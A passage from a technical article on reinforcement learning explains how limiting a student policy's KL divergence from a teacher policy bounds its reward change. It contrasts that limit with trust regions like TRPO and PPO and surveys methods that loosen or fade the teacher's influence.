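To prove it, write the difference in expected return as a sum over trajectories:

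$$J(\pi_S)-J(\pi_T)=\sum_\tau\big(P_S(\tau)-P_T(\tau)\big)\big(G(\tau)-G_{\min}\big),$$

where $G(\tau)$ is the return and $G_{\min}$ the lowest possible one. Subtracting $G_{\min}$ changes nothing, because the probability differences sum to zero. Only the trajectories that the student makes more likely add to the sum. Their extra probability comes to the total variation between the two policies, and each counts for at most $R$, so the gain is at most $R$ times the total variation. Total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, as before. Swapping the student and the teacher gives the same limit on losses.

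In the example, $R$ is 3. At 0.12 nats the limit is 0.74, and the best student gains 0.42. At 0.75 nats the limit is 1.84, and the best student gains 1.25. A student can also lose reward within the bound. The worst student at 0.12 nats earns about 1.04, losing most of the 0.30 that the teacher earns above the minimum. A bound on distance restricts how much the policy changes but does not ensure that the change is an improvement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about KL penalties.

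At 2 nats the limit equals $R$, so it no longer rules anything out. A student that deviates by 0.04 nats a week reaches 2 nats in 50 weeks. The 0.02-nat bound that kept every probability within ten percentage points also keeps the expected return within a tenth of its range, but it leaves the student very little freedom over a long run. The inequality is therefore most useful for short runs or very small changes.

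Many learned rewards have no fixed range. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) replaces the range with a condition on how often the teacher produces extreme rewards. If extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A reward with a range of width $R$ meets this condition with $\sigma = R/2$, which gives the earlier limit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) recounts that experiments had already found gains that grew with the square root of the KL. Mroueh's limit holds for any training algorithm, but it depends on the teacher. If the teacher produces extreme rewards more often, the limit gains a term proportional to the KL itself.

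### Predicting the gain before training

The square-root limit is loose. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tilted student's gain over the teacher is exactly λ times the sum of the reverse and forward KL. At λ = 1 in the example, these are 0.75 and 0.49 nats, which add up to the gain of 1.25, up to rounding. The proof averages the logarithmic form of the tilting formula over the student's actions and then over the teacher's, and subtracts the second average from the first to cancel ln Z.

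An operator can estimate the gain without training anything. The tilted student's average reward is the teacher's average with each sample weighted by $e^{r/\lambda}/Z$, so samples from the teacher and their rewards are enough. The same samples also give the KL divergence. The operator could repeat the calculation for many values of λ, plot reward against KL divergence, and use the curve to choose δ.

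The estimate gets harder as λ falls, because a few high-reward samples get most of the weight. In the example, there is a 36% chance that 20 recorded decisions don't include the third action, in which case the estimate would miss most of the possible gain. In their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt to estimate the reward.

A further difficulty with a machine is that reweighting whole maintenance runs would make the estimate too high. It would favour runs in which the wear happened to be slow, and no student can control that chance. This problem doesn't arise with text, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token.

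Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared this theoretical limit with the reward existing methods achieve on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering harmful prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. They tested the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, as well as DPO, which trains directly on people's preferences. All three fell well below the limit at every distance tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N came close without training the model, by sampling N responses from the teacher and keeping the one with the highest reward.

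Best-of-N isn't exactly optimal. In the three-action example, best-of-2 earns 1.56 at 0.07 nats from the teacher, while the best possible student at that distance earns 1.61. Best-of-N also takes a lot of compute, needing almost 10,000 responses to each prompt near the far end of the curve. That many samples can take the policy at most 8.2 nats from the teacher, by Mroueh's formula, $\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}$.

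The paper attributes the gap to a structural limitation of the training methods, but it also suggests that they may have used too few samples per prompt or badly scaled rewards. The result for DPO is less surprising than the others, since DPO never optimises the reward that the comparison measures. Still, a trained student may earn less reward than it could at its distance from the teacher. If best-of-N with a modest N earns more at the same distance, the training has room to improve.

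### The square-wave teacher

Nazari and colleagues used a grid with an obvious best route to test how much a student gains from a looser bound. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the target gives 100. The straight route scores 85 in total and the teacher's route, which makes square detours, scores 60, so a student can gain up to 25 points. The students' starting network already took the straight route, so the bound had to pull them back towards the teacher. Most runs used forward KL, so the tilting formula doesn't apply to them.

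The first teacher was "determined", meaning that in every square it chose one preferred move about 98% of the time. A larger δ gave a higher reward, as the theory predicts. But after 5,000 rounds of training the reward still oscillated widely around a steady level, because the students had settled on random policies. Forward KL makes this likely. It prevents a student from dropping the teacher's preferred move entirely, but at δ = 0.2 a student that spreads its deviation evenly can choose other moves about 22% of the time. Constraining entropy made the students less random.

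The researchers then added clipping, which exempts more disagreements from the full penalty at lower values of ρ.

| Clipping level ρ | What the student learned |
|---|---|
| 70 or 75 | The straight route |
| 80 or 85 | One detour, then straight |
| 90 | A random policy that never settled on one route |
| 95 | Two detours, then straight |
| 100 (no clipping) | Not exactly the teacher's route |

Nazari and colleagues attribute the failure at 90 to the random policy already being much better than the worse of the two neighbouring routes, but not good enough to reach the better one. The useful range is narrow. At 75 the teacher has no visible influence on the route, and at 95 the student keeps two pointless detours. An operator would have to find a suitable level by trial and error, and the route they want might lie at a level where training doesn't settle.

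The second, less confident teacher moved at random in many squares. Its students' rewards varied more and were slightly lower on average. Clipping helped only at much lower levels, and even at a setting printed as 0.4 (possibly meaning 40%), the student stayed random. Like reverse KL, forward KL penalises a student for being decisive where the teacher has no preference. For example, if the teacher gives four moves equal probability and the student makes one of them 97% of the time, splitting the rest evenly, the forward KL is 2.1 nats.

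With reverse KL, the determined teacher's student returned to the teacher's route at every δ tested. Nazari and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, because the square wave is the only way this teacher reaches the target. But the teacher also makes other moves about 2% of the time, so the best student at any positive δ should earn at least a little more than the teacher. This probably happened because of how training went, or because the δ values were too small for the gain to show, and not because the bound prevents any gain. Adding clipping did produce different levels of reward.

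The student of the less confident teacher, also trained under reverse KL, learned roughly the square wave with a few random moves. As δ rose, its moves became less random and its reward approached the square wave's 60. This student improved on its teacher by following the teacher's best route more consistently, which is the kind of correction that reverse KL makes easiest.

With a Hellinger constraint, the student did not follow the determined teacher and walked straight, for a reward of 85. Other settings gave similar results. Removing the entropy constraint made the student more random but did not make it follow the teacher more closely. One possible reason is that the Hellinger penalty for complete disagreement is at most λ per step, compared with about 5λ for reverse KL with this teacher. A larger λ could in principle offset this weaker penalty.

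The square-root limit guarantees nothing about any of these students, because a per-step δ of 0.2 allows 8 nats over a 40-step run, far beyond the point where the limit rules anything out. The experiments used small grids and a teacher designed by hand to be wasteful. They show that the bound can shape a route, but not how much reward a student would lose because of it in a factory or a hospital. No operator judged whether a route with one pointless detour is easier to accept than a straight one.

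### Leaping over walls

The wall-leaping teacher is more realistic because it learned its policy through training and was good at its task until the rules changed. The bound kept the student closer to the old route, as the distances given earlier show (0.89 without a bound and 0.23 with δ at 0.3), but those distances don't measure how much reward the student gave up.

The student also left about a quarter of its allowance unused. The best student under this bound would normally use all of it, since the unbounded student moved much further from the teacher. The entropy constraint probably explains the unused allowance, because it pushes the student towards a single definite route. Routes on a grid differ by whole steps and leaps, so the next better one may have been just over the limit. In this case, an operator could retrain with a slightly larger δ, which might make a noticeably better route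 available.

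## How does a bound around the teacher differ from a trust region?

Most reinforcement-learning programs already use a trust region, which limits the size of each update. Each update starts where the last one finished, so the student can still end up anywhere. A bound around the teacher instead limits how far from the teacher the student can end up. The formulas look almost the same, and several papers call both "trust regions".

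### Why updates have to be small

Training estimates each action's *advantage* from runs of the current policy. The advantage is how much the expected return changes if the student takes that action once and otherwise follows its current policy. If the student changes many decisions at once, even exact advantages may not predict how its return will change.

Suppose a technician makes two checks before restarting a machine, and either check would catch a loose belt. Each skipped check raises the reward by 1, but skipping both leads to damage that lowers it by 10 on average. The current policy makes both checks. Skipping either one therefore has an advantage of +1, because the technician still makes the other. A student that acts on both estimates skips both checks, and its reward falls by 8 on average, even though the two advantages add up to a gain of 2.

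Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the change in return, now known as the performance difference lemma:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here γ is the discount per step and $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage under the old policy. To prove it, let $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the old policy's expected return from state $s$. The advantage is then the average of $r_t+\gamma V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$. Adding up the discounted terms along a run cancels every $V_{\text{old}}$ except the starting state's, which leaves the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

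The average is over the states the new policy visits. In the example, these include a state the old policy never reached, where the technician has skipped the first check. Skipping the second check there has an advantage of 1 − 10 = −9, and adding the +1 from skipping the first gives the correct total of −8. Training uses the old policy's records, which don't include this state, so it averages the advantages over the old policy's states instead. This approximation is the *surrogate* objective.

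The approximation is good for small changes. If the student skips each check with probability α, the surrogate predicts a gain of 2α, while the true gain is 2α − 10α². The true gain is largest at α = 0.1 and disappears at 0.2. The error grows as α² because the damage requires two departures from the old policy.

Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration builds on this. The new policy follows the old one with probability 1 − α and an improved policy with probability α. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and the improved policy has an average advantage of $\mathbb{A}$ on the same scale, then $\alpha=(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/4R$ guarantees an improvement. This choice of α is very cautious. With the maintenance problem's discount of 0.999 and an average advantage of a tenth of $R$, the student would follow the improved policy in one decision out of 40,000.

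### From mixtures to TRPO

Mixtures are also unwieldy for neural networks. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any new policy:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge L_{\text{old}}(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

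$L_{\text{old}}$ is the old return plus the surrogate gain, and ε is the largest absolute advantage. The KL divergence is an average over the old policy's actions. The right-hand side equals the old return when $\pi_{\text{new}}=\pi_{\text{old}}$, so maximising it at every update never lowers the true return, provided the advantages are exact.

The constant $C$ is too large to use. The paper's robot experiments used a discount of 0.99, which makes $C$ equal to 39,600ε per nat, while the surrogate gain can't exceed 100ε. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint that the average KL of an update stay below δ, and set δ to 0.01. For a step of that size, the penalty in the bound is at least 396ε, which is more than the largest possible gain, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

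Experiments support the choice of δ = 0.01. With it, the resulting algorithm, TRPO, taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. A version with a fixed penalty instead of a fixed KL limit did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward. Limiting the KL in every state was practical only for balancing a pole on a cart, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. Two papers on language models, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) and *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), still start from the same lower bound.

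TRPO computes an update in four steps:

1. It approximates the surrogate gain by a straight line, $g\cdot\Delta\theta$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\Delta\theta$ the change in the student's parameters.
2. It approximates the KL by a quadratic, $\frac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly changes in the parameters alter the action probabilities.
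3. It moves in the direction $v=F^{-1}g$, the *natural gradient*, by $\sqrt{2\delta/v^\top Fv}$, the length at which the quadratic reaches δ.
4. It checks the real surrogate and the real KL, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the KL is within δ. This is the line search.

For the technician who repairs a grade-4 machine 10% of the time, $F$ is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if the only parameter is the log-odds of repairing. With δ = 0.01, the full step adds 0.47 to the log-odds, which raises the repair rate to 15.1%. The actual KL is 0.0113, slightly over the limit, so the line search rejects the step. Half the step raises the repair rate to 12.3% and keeps the KL within the limit. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

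The choice between average and per-state limits also matters for trust regions, and *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018) shows that one update can have both. The method first computes the best new action probabilities in each sampled state, then fits the network to them. These probabilities are an exponential tilt of the current policy by the advantages, with a weaker tilt in any state that would otherwise exceed its own limit. The practical version ignores states that are already over their limit and stops when the average reaches δ. It outperformed TRPO on simulated robots. An operator could replace the current policy with the teacher in the same formula to limit the student's distance from the teacher both on average and in each state.

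### What PPO's clipping does

TRPO has to solve a constrained problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes as highly inefficient for large tasks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a cheaper substitute, PPO, which needs only ordinary gradients. Let $\rho$ be the new policy's probability of a recorded action divided by the old policy's. PPO maximises the average of

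$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage and the clip function replaces any value outside the interval with the nearest end point. A common ε is 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with $\rho$ up to 1.2 and is flat beyond. If it is negative, the objective is flat below 0.8. On the flat parts, the action no longer contributes to the gradient.

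Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move further but doesn't prevent it. If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, no state's KL could exceed about 0.02 nats, but clipping doesn't keep them there. Suppose repairing at grade 4 has a positive advantage and the student has raised its probability from 10% to 12%. The same network also chooses the action at grade 3, and updates for grade 3 may push the grade-4 probability up to 30%. The KL at grade 4 would then be 0.12 nats, and the clipped term would provide no gradient to reduce it. Vuong and colleagues note that PPO resembles the constrained problem but doesn't exactly match it.

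### A hundred small updates

Neither method limits how far the student moves in total. Suppose a policy samples the amount of lubricant to apply from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 ml and a standard deviation of 10 ml. If training changes only the mean, the KL between two versions of the policy is the squared difference of their means divided by twice the variance. An update that raises the mean by 1 ml therefore produces a KL of 1/200 = 0.005 nats, which is within TRPO's limit.

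After 100 such updates the mean is 200 ml, and the policy is 10,000/200 = 50 nats from where it started. The original policy would apply 200 ml or more less than once in 10²³ decisions. Adding up the divergences of the separate updates gives only 0.5 nats. That sum would be right on average if each update moved the mean up or down at random, but updates that follow a reward often move it in the same direction for a long time.

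TRPO's robot policies were also normal distributions, trained for 200 updates with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats each. If every update had moved the mean in the same direction and left the spread unchanged, the final policies would have been 400 nats from the starting ones. That distance didn't matter for robots learning from scratch, but it matters to an operator whose starting policy follows the plant's manual.

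Under a teacher bound of 0.5 nats, the mean has to stay between 90 and 110 ml, however many updates the student makes. Limiting the number of updates is a poor substitute, because the worst-case distance from the teacher grows with the square of the number of updates. Ten updates of 0.005 nats each can move the student 0.5 nats from the teacher.

A teacher bound doesn't limit the size of each update, though. A single update could move the student's mean from 90 to 110 ml, a change of 2 nats, without violating the bound. The advantages estimated at 90 ml may be useless at 110 ml, so the student usually needs a trust region as well.

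### Both limits in one objective

For a single decision, both limits can enter as penalties. Let $\pi_k$ be the student after $k$ updates, κ the price of moving away from $\pi_k$, and λ the price of distance from the teacher. Each update maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T),$$

and the solution is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a)\propto \pi_k(a)^{\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\lambda}}\;\pi_T(a)^{\frac{\lambda}{\kappa+\lambda}}\;e^{r(a)/(\kappa+\lambda)}.$$

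Training converges when $\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k$. Substituting this into the solution cancels κ and leaves the teacher tilted by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which is the best student for that value of λ. So κ affects only how quickly the student converges, and λ determines the policy it converges to.

If λ is zero, no penalty keeps the student near the teacher, and the effects of its updates accumulate. Ten updates at κ = 10 multiply the starting probabilities by $e^{r/10}$ ten times, which has the same effect as a single update with a penalty coefficient of 1. Twenty updates are equivalent to a single update with a coefficient of 0.5. The table applies this to the earlier three-action example, in which the student starts as a copy of the teacher and a policy that always takes the best action is 3.0 nats from the teacher.

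| Updates | Distance from teacher with κ = 10, λ = 0 (nats) | Distance from teacher with κ = 9, λ = 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 2.49 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 3.00 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The first update is identical in both columns, and no update in either column moves the student by more than 0.01 nats, so the two runs are hard to tell apart by update size alone. The program can hold the student at a chosen δ by adjusting λ as a Lagrange multiplier, without changing κ. Ziegler and colleagues combined the limits in a similar way, using PPO's clipping alongside their adjustable penalty.

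Dropping the trust region and keeping only the teacher bound would give up the theory behind safe updates. *Learning to Constrain Policy Optimization with Virtual Trust Region* (2022) warns that centring a limit on any policy other than the one that collected the data breaks the guarantee of steady improvement. The paper adds a second trust region around a "virtual" policy and proves that its choice of policy preserves the guarantee, but an arbitrary choice may not. There is no such proof for a fixed teacher. The missing guarantee matters less to an operator who trains in simulation and adopts only the final policy.

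### Distance from the teacher as a cost

A program can also try to respect the teacher bound at every update, instead of waiting for a multiplier to settle. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for problems where a cost, such as damage done by a robot, accumulates alongside the reward and its expected total must not exceed a limit $d$. The method estimates advantages for both the cost and the reward. Each update then maximises the surrogate reward while keeping the predicted total cost to at most $d$ and the average KL from the previous policy to at most δ.

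The obvious cost for a teacher bound is the log-ratio $\ln\frac{\pi_S(a\mid s)}{\pi_T(a\mid s)}$, since its expected total over a run is the reverse KL. But the method assumes that the cost of an action is fixed, and this one changes with the student. The program could freeze it at the start of each update, using $c_k=\ln(\pi_k/\pi_T)$. In every state,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c_k(s,a)]+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k).$$

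The frozen cost therefore leaves out exactly the distance that the trust region limits. When δ is 0.01, an operator could compensate by setting the teacher limit about 0.01 nats per step lower. Achiam and colleagues tested safety limits on simulated robots, so it is an open question whether this works well for a teacher bound.

Their guarantee would be of little help here. The worst-case excess over the limit after an update is

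$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ at 0.01 and γ at 0.99, that is 1,400 times $\varepsilon_C$. A teacher limit of 0.05 nats per step comes to a discounted total of 5 nats. Even if no state's expected cost advantage exceeded 0.01 nats, the worst case would be 14 nats above that. The method probably does much better in practice, but an operator would have to measure the distance to know. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) adds a projection that keeps every update's constrained problem solvable, and matched or beat earlier methods in its tests.

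### What recent methods hold in place

Several methods from 2026 also use a KL limit or penalty that is easy to mistake for a teacher bound. Readers can tell them apart by checking which policy the method limits and which policy it measures the KL divergence from.

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* covers language-model agents whose tasks take minutes. Many workers generate runs with old copies of the student while training continues, so the copy that produced a run may be many updates behind. The paper's method, KLPO, penalises the student's distance from the copy that collected the data. It fits the log-ratio between student and copy by least squares, which avoids multiplying by probability ratios that can become extreme and that PPO would clip. When a batch mixes several copies, each implies a different target, and the student ends up at a compromise that depends on the copies' ages.

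KLPO has no separate reference model, and the workers keep receiving newer copies of the student. Its anchor therefore moves with the student, and small moves can accumulate, as in the table's middle column. If a plant collected all its data under the old procedure and never refreshed it, the anchor would instead be the teacher. The paper's results are theoretical, and it leaves large-scale tests to later work.

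In Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is the student itself with extra information. After a failed attempt at a programming problem, the model sees the error message or a successful attempt, and the student learns to match the token probabilities that the better-informed model gives. This teacher changes as the student learns, which can make training unstable. The researchers therefore limit its KL from the initial teacher by blending the two:

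$$q\propto q_{\text{initial}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;q_{\text{current}}^{\,\alpha},\qquad \alpha=0.01.$$

With this weight, the blend's KL from the initial teacher is at most 1/99 of the initial teacher's KL from the current one. They also tried using a moving average of the student's parameters as the teacher, but this only slows the teacher's drift from its initial parameters. After 100 updates at the same α, the initial parameters make up 37% of the average, and their share keeps shrinking.

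| Teacher | Best accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, no limit | 36.1% | 29.8% |
| Frozen at the start | 48.8% | 44.4% |
| Moving average | 49.3% | 45.3% |
| Blend with the initial teacher | 50.6% | 45.6% |

These results are for an 8-billion-parameter model over the first 90 training steps, with three runs each. Training without a limit eventually diverged. The blend's lead over the frozen teacher is within the noise for best accuracy but clearer for average accuracy. The difficulty for an operator is that the limit applies to the teacher that has seen the feedback. The student has to answer without that feedback, and nothing limits how far it moves from its first version.

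Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation*, train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher on text the student writes. Early in training, that text is often too poor for the teacher's guidance to be of much use. They therefore generate the first batches with a third policy, the one closest to the teacher among those within a KL of ε from the student. This policy is again a blend of the student's and teacher's probabilities, with the weight at each position found by binary search. The limit ε shrinks to zero over the first 15 to 50 updates, after which the student writes all the text itself.

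Here the limit surrounds the student and restricts movement *towards* the teacher. Even a small ε can add up over a long text. At 0.01 nats per token, the data-collection policy may be 72 nats from the student over the maximum length of 7,168 tokens. The method raised the average score on mathematics tests from 32.3% to 33.2% for one pair of models and from 44.0% to 44.4% for another. Keeping ε fixed throughout training gave 32.6% and 43.8%. Selection may explain part of these small gains, because Plyusov and colleagues reported the best of 15 settings for their method, while ordinary imitation had no settings to choose from.

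None of the three guarantees a limit on how far the final policy is from the old procedure, and neither does TRPO or PPO alone. Such a guarantee requires comparing the student with a fixed teacher. The combined objective does this if the program adjusts λ to keep the divergence within δ, and so does Constrained Policy Optimization with the teacher's log-ratio as a cost. Both can still finish over the limit, so the operator should measure the final student's divergence on new runs generated by that student before relying on δ.

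## When should the bound be loosened, moved or dropped?

Limiting the student's distance from the teacher sometimes does more harm than good. The teacher may perform so poorly that every good policy lies outside the limit. Or it may perform well by using information that the student doesn't have, so the student can't copy it. The operator can raise δ, gradually reduce the teacher's influence during training, replace the teacher with a newer policy, or train without a teacher.

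### A teacher that the student cannot copy

*TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem of missing information with a maze called Tiger Door. The corridor forks, with a reward down one branch and a trap down the other, and the two swap places at random between runs. The teacher can see which is which and walks straight to the reward. The student can't, but it could find out by pressing a button elsewhere in the maze. A student that imitates the teacher learns the average of what the teacher does at the fork, so it goes left or right with equal probability and reaches the reward half the time. It never learns to press the button, because the teacher has no need to.

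A tight bound can leave this student with no permitted policy. Suppose the teacher gives 98% of the probability to its chosen move and spreads the rest over the other three, as before. At the fork, a student that picks a side at random has a reverse KL of 1.8 nats, and no student without the information can get below 1.7. Walking to the button adds 5.0 nats of reverse KL for each step against the teacher's advice, or 15 nats if the button is three steps away. If δ is 1 nat per run, the student can neither guess at the fork nor walk to the button. The best permitted student is guaranteed to be as good as the teacher only when the student can copy the teacher.

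An experienced factory technician may replace a machine at grade 2 because the bearing sounds wrong. If the records contain only the grade, a teacher fitted to them will replace grade-2 machines at random, perhaps one in five, and a student that stays close will do the same. Raising δ would let the student stop the random replacements, but it still wouldn't know which bearings are failing. Adding a microphone, or an inspection action that the operator exempts from the bound, would help more than raising δ.

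An operator who loosens the bound state by state needs to include the earlier states where the student could gather information, not only the states where it can't follow the teacher. ADVISOR, an earlier method that Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues tested, first trains a policy purely to imitate, then relies more on the reward in states where that policy and the teacher disagree. In Tiger Door it did about as well as plain imitation, because the disagreement appears only at the fork, and by then the student should already have turned off towards the button.

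### Using the teacher for a faster start

Some developers want a teacher only because it saves training time. *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues, 2018) adds a penalty for disagreeing with the teacher to the usual training loss, then shrinks the penalty's weight λ to zero. The penalty is the cross-entropy between teacher and student in the states the student visits. In any given state, this equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change, so both have the same gradient with respect to the student's policy.

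The tests used 30 three-dimensional game tasks, scored on a scale where 100 is human level. The teacher was a small network that scored 39.7 after 10 billion frames of play, and the students were much larger networks.

| Weight λ on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Fixed at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Fixed at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
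| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| From 2 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.0 | 51.5 |
| From 2 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.2 | 50.3 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

After 1 billion frames, every student with a teacher scores well above the one without, and the schedules score about the same. After 10 billion, the students with a fixed weight are still near the teacher's level, more than ten points below the student without a teacher. Even some of the fading schedules gained little or nothing by the end. Each score averages the best three agents in a population, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

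The automatic schedule came from population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. The method periodically compares each agent with another, replaces its network and settings with the other's if the other is clearly better, and then varies the settings slightly. In the best agent, λ had become almost negligible after about 2 billion frames.

Nazari and colleagues describe kickstarting as a special case of their own problem, with δ infinite. An infinite bound never binds, so the correct multiplier is zero, and they take this as support for shrinking λ to zero. The argument supports the final value of λ but doesn't explain the schedule, because with δ infinite their algorithm would set λ to zero at the first update and leave it there. All the fading schedules in the table end at zero, yet their final scores range from 50.3 to 60.8. The teacher affects how fast the student learns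 and perhaps which local optimum it reaches, and the duality argument doesn't account for either effect. Nazari and colleagues also call the schedule hand-crafted, although Schmitt and colleagues mainly left it to population-based training and tried hand-made schedules for comparison.

Fading can also apply to the text a language model trains on. *SAKI* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the method of Plyusov and colleagues, in which a blend of student and teacher generates the early training text. The student proposes each token, and the program replaces it only as often as the blend requires, which is at most 7% of the time when the blend is at most 0.01 nats from the student.

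None of these methods limits how far the finished student can end up from the teacher. They suit an operator who is short of training time, but not one who has promised staff that their schedule will stay familiar.

### Letting the reward set the teacher's weight

The right schedule is hard to guess, as the table shows. Shenfeld and colleagues propose setting the weight by comparison with a student that has no teacher. Their algorithm, TGRL, trains two students at once. The auxiliary student, $\pi_R$, learns from the reward alone. The main student, $\pi$, solves

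$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)+\alpha J_I(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_R(\pi)\ge J_R(\pi_R).$$

$J_R$ is the expected return, and $J_I$ is higher the more the student's actions agree with the teacher's. The constraint requires the main student to earn at least as much as the auxiliary one, since otherwise the teacher is doing harm. Adding the constraint with a multiplier λ gives $(1+\lambda)J_R(\pi)+\alpha J_I(\pi)-\lambda J_R(\pi_R)$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ doesn't change which $\pi$ is best, and it shows that the teacher counts with weight $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$. The multiplier follows the rule

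$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda-\mu\,\big[J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R)\big],$$

where μ is a step size and λ can't go below zero. If the main student is ahead, λ falls and the teacher's weight rises towards α. If it is behind, the weight shrinks. With α = 1, the weight is 1 when λ is 0 and 0.1 when λ is 9. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in this rule, which would give the teacher more weight when it was doing harm.)

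TGRL estimates the difference between the two students' returns from stored runs, because running both students often enough to compare them would take a lot of data. It applies the performance difference lemma twice. The average advantage of the recorded actions under $\pi_R$ measures how far the data's return exceeds that of $\pi_R$, and the average under $\pi$ does the same for $\pi$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $J_R(\pi)-J_R(\pi_R)$.

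The hardest test was turning a pen to a target angle with a simulated robot hand, by touch alone. The teacher could see the pen and succeeded 78% of the time. A student trained with TGRL reached 73%, compared with 54% for one that only imitated the teacher and 47% for one that learned only from the reward. TGRL also worked with weaker teachers. In Tiger Door, the students of teachers that succeeded 40%, 80% and 100% of the time all reached 100%. In Lava Crossing, a harder maze where a standard reward-only learner never succeeded, they reached 65%, 97% and 100%.

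The rival method COSIL is closer to corrective reinforcement learning, because it adjusts a multiplier to hold the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues tried eight distances on each task. With the best distance, COSIL matched TGRL on three of the four tasks, but its average over all eight distances was much worse. An operator who picks δ without trial runs should expect a result nearer the average. However, this comparison measures only reward, and an operator may accept less reward in exchange for a more familiar policy.

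TGRL works less well if the student has to get worse before it gets better. The auxiliary student may also learn nothing, in which case the constraint has no effect, λ falls to zero, and the teacher keeps its full weight, however bad the teacher is. To make this less likely, the two students share their stored runs, so the auxiliary student can learn from whatever the main one discovers.

### Weak teachers

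A student trained with a fixed penalty can still outperform a weak teacher. *Proximal Policy Distillation* (Spigler, 2025) trains a new network using PPO's objective with an added forward KL penalty of constant weight. Spigler made weak teachers by adding random noise to the weights of good ones. The table gives scores as a fraction of the undamaged teacher's score, for students with larger networks than their teachers.

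| Policy | Four Atari games | Four Procgen games |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged teacher | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Student imitating on the teacher's runs | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Student imitating on its own runs | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Student with reward and penalty | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The Procgen result is smaller than the Atari one but more certain, because the Atari intervals are wide (0.48 to 0.80 for the last row and 0.30 to 0.64 for the row above). The reward mattered less when the teachers were undamaged. On a wider set of Atari games, the larger students reached 1.10 times the teacher's score with the reward and 1.09 times without it. Varying the penalty weight from 0.5 to 5 made little difference, though students with a lower weight learned more slowly and ended up slightly better.

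This looks inconsistent with kickstarting, where a fixed weight lowered the student's score by more than ten points. Training length may explain the difference. Spigler's students trained for about 2 million steps, and Schmitt and colleagues' fixed-weight students also looked good early on. A bound can therefore look harmless in a short pilot run but hold the student back in a long one.

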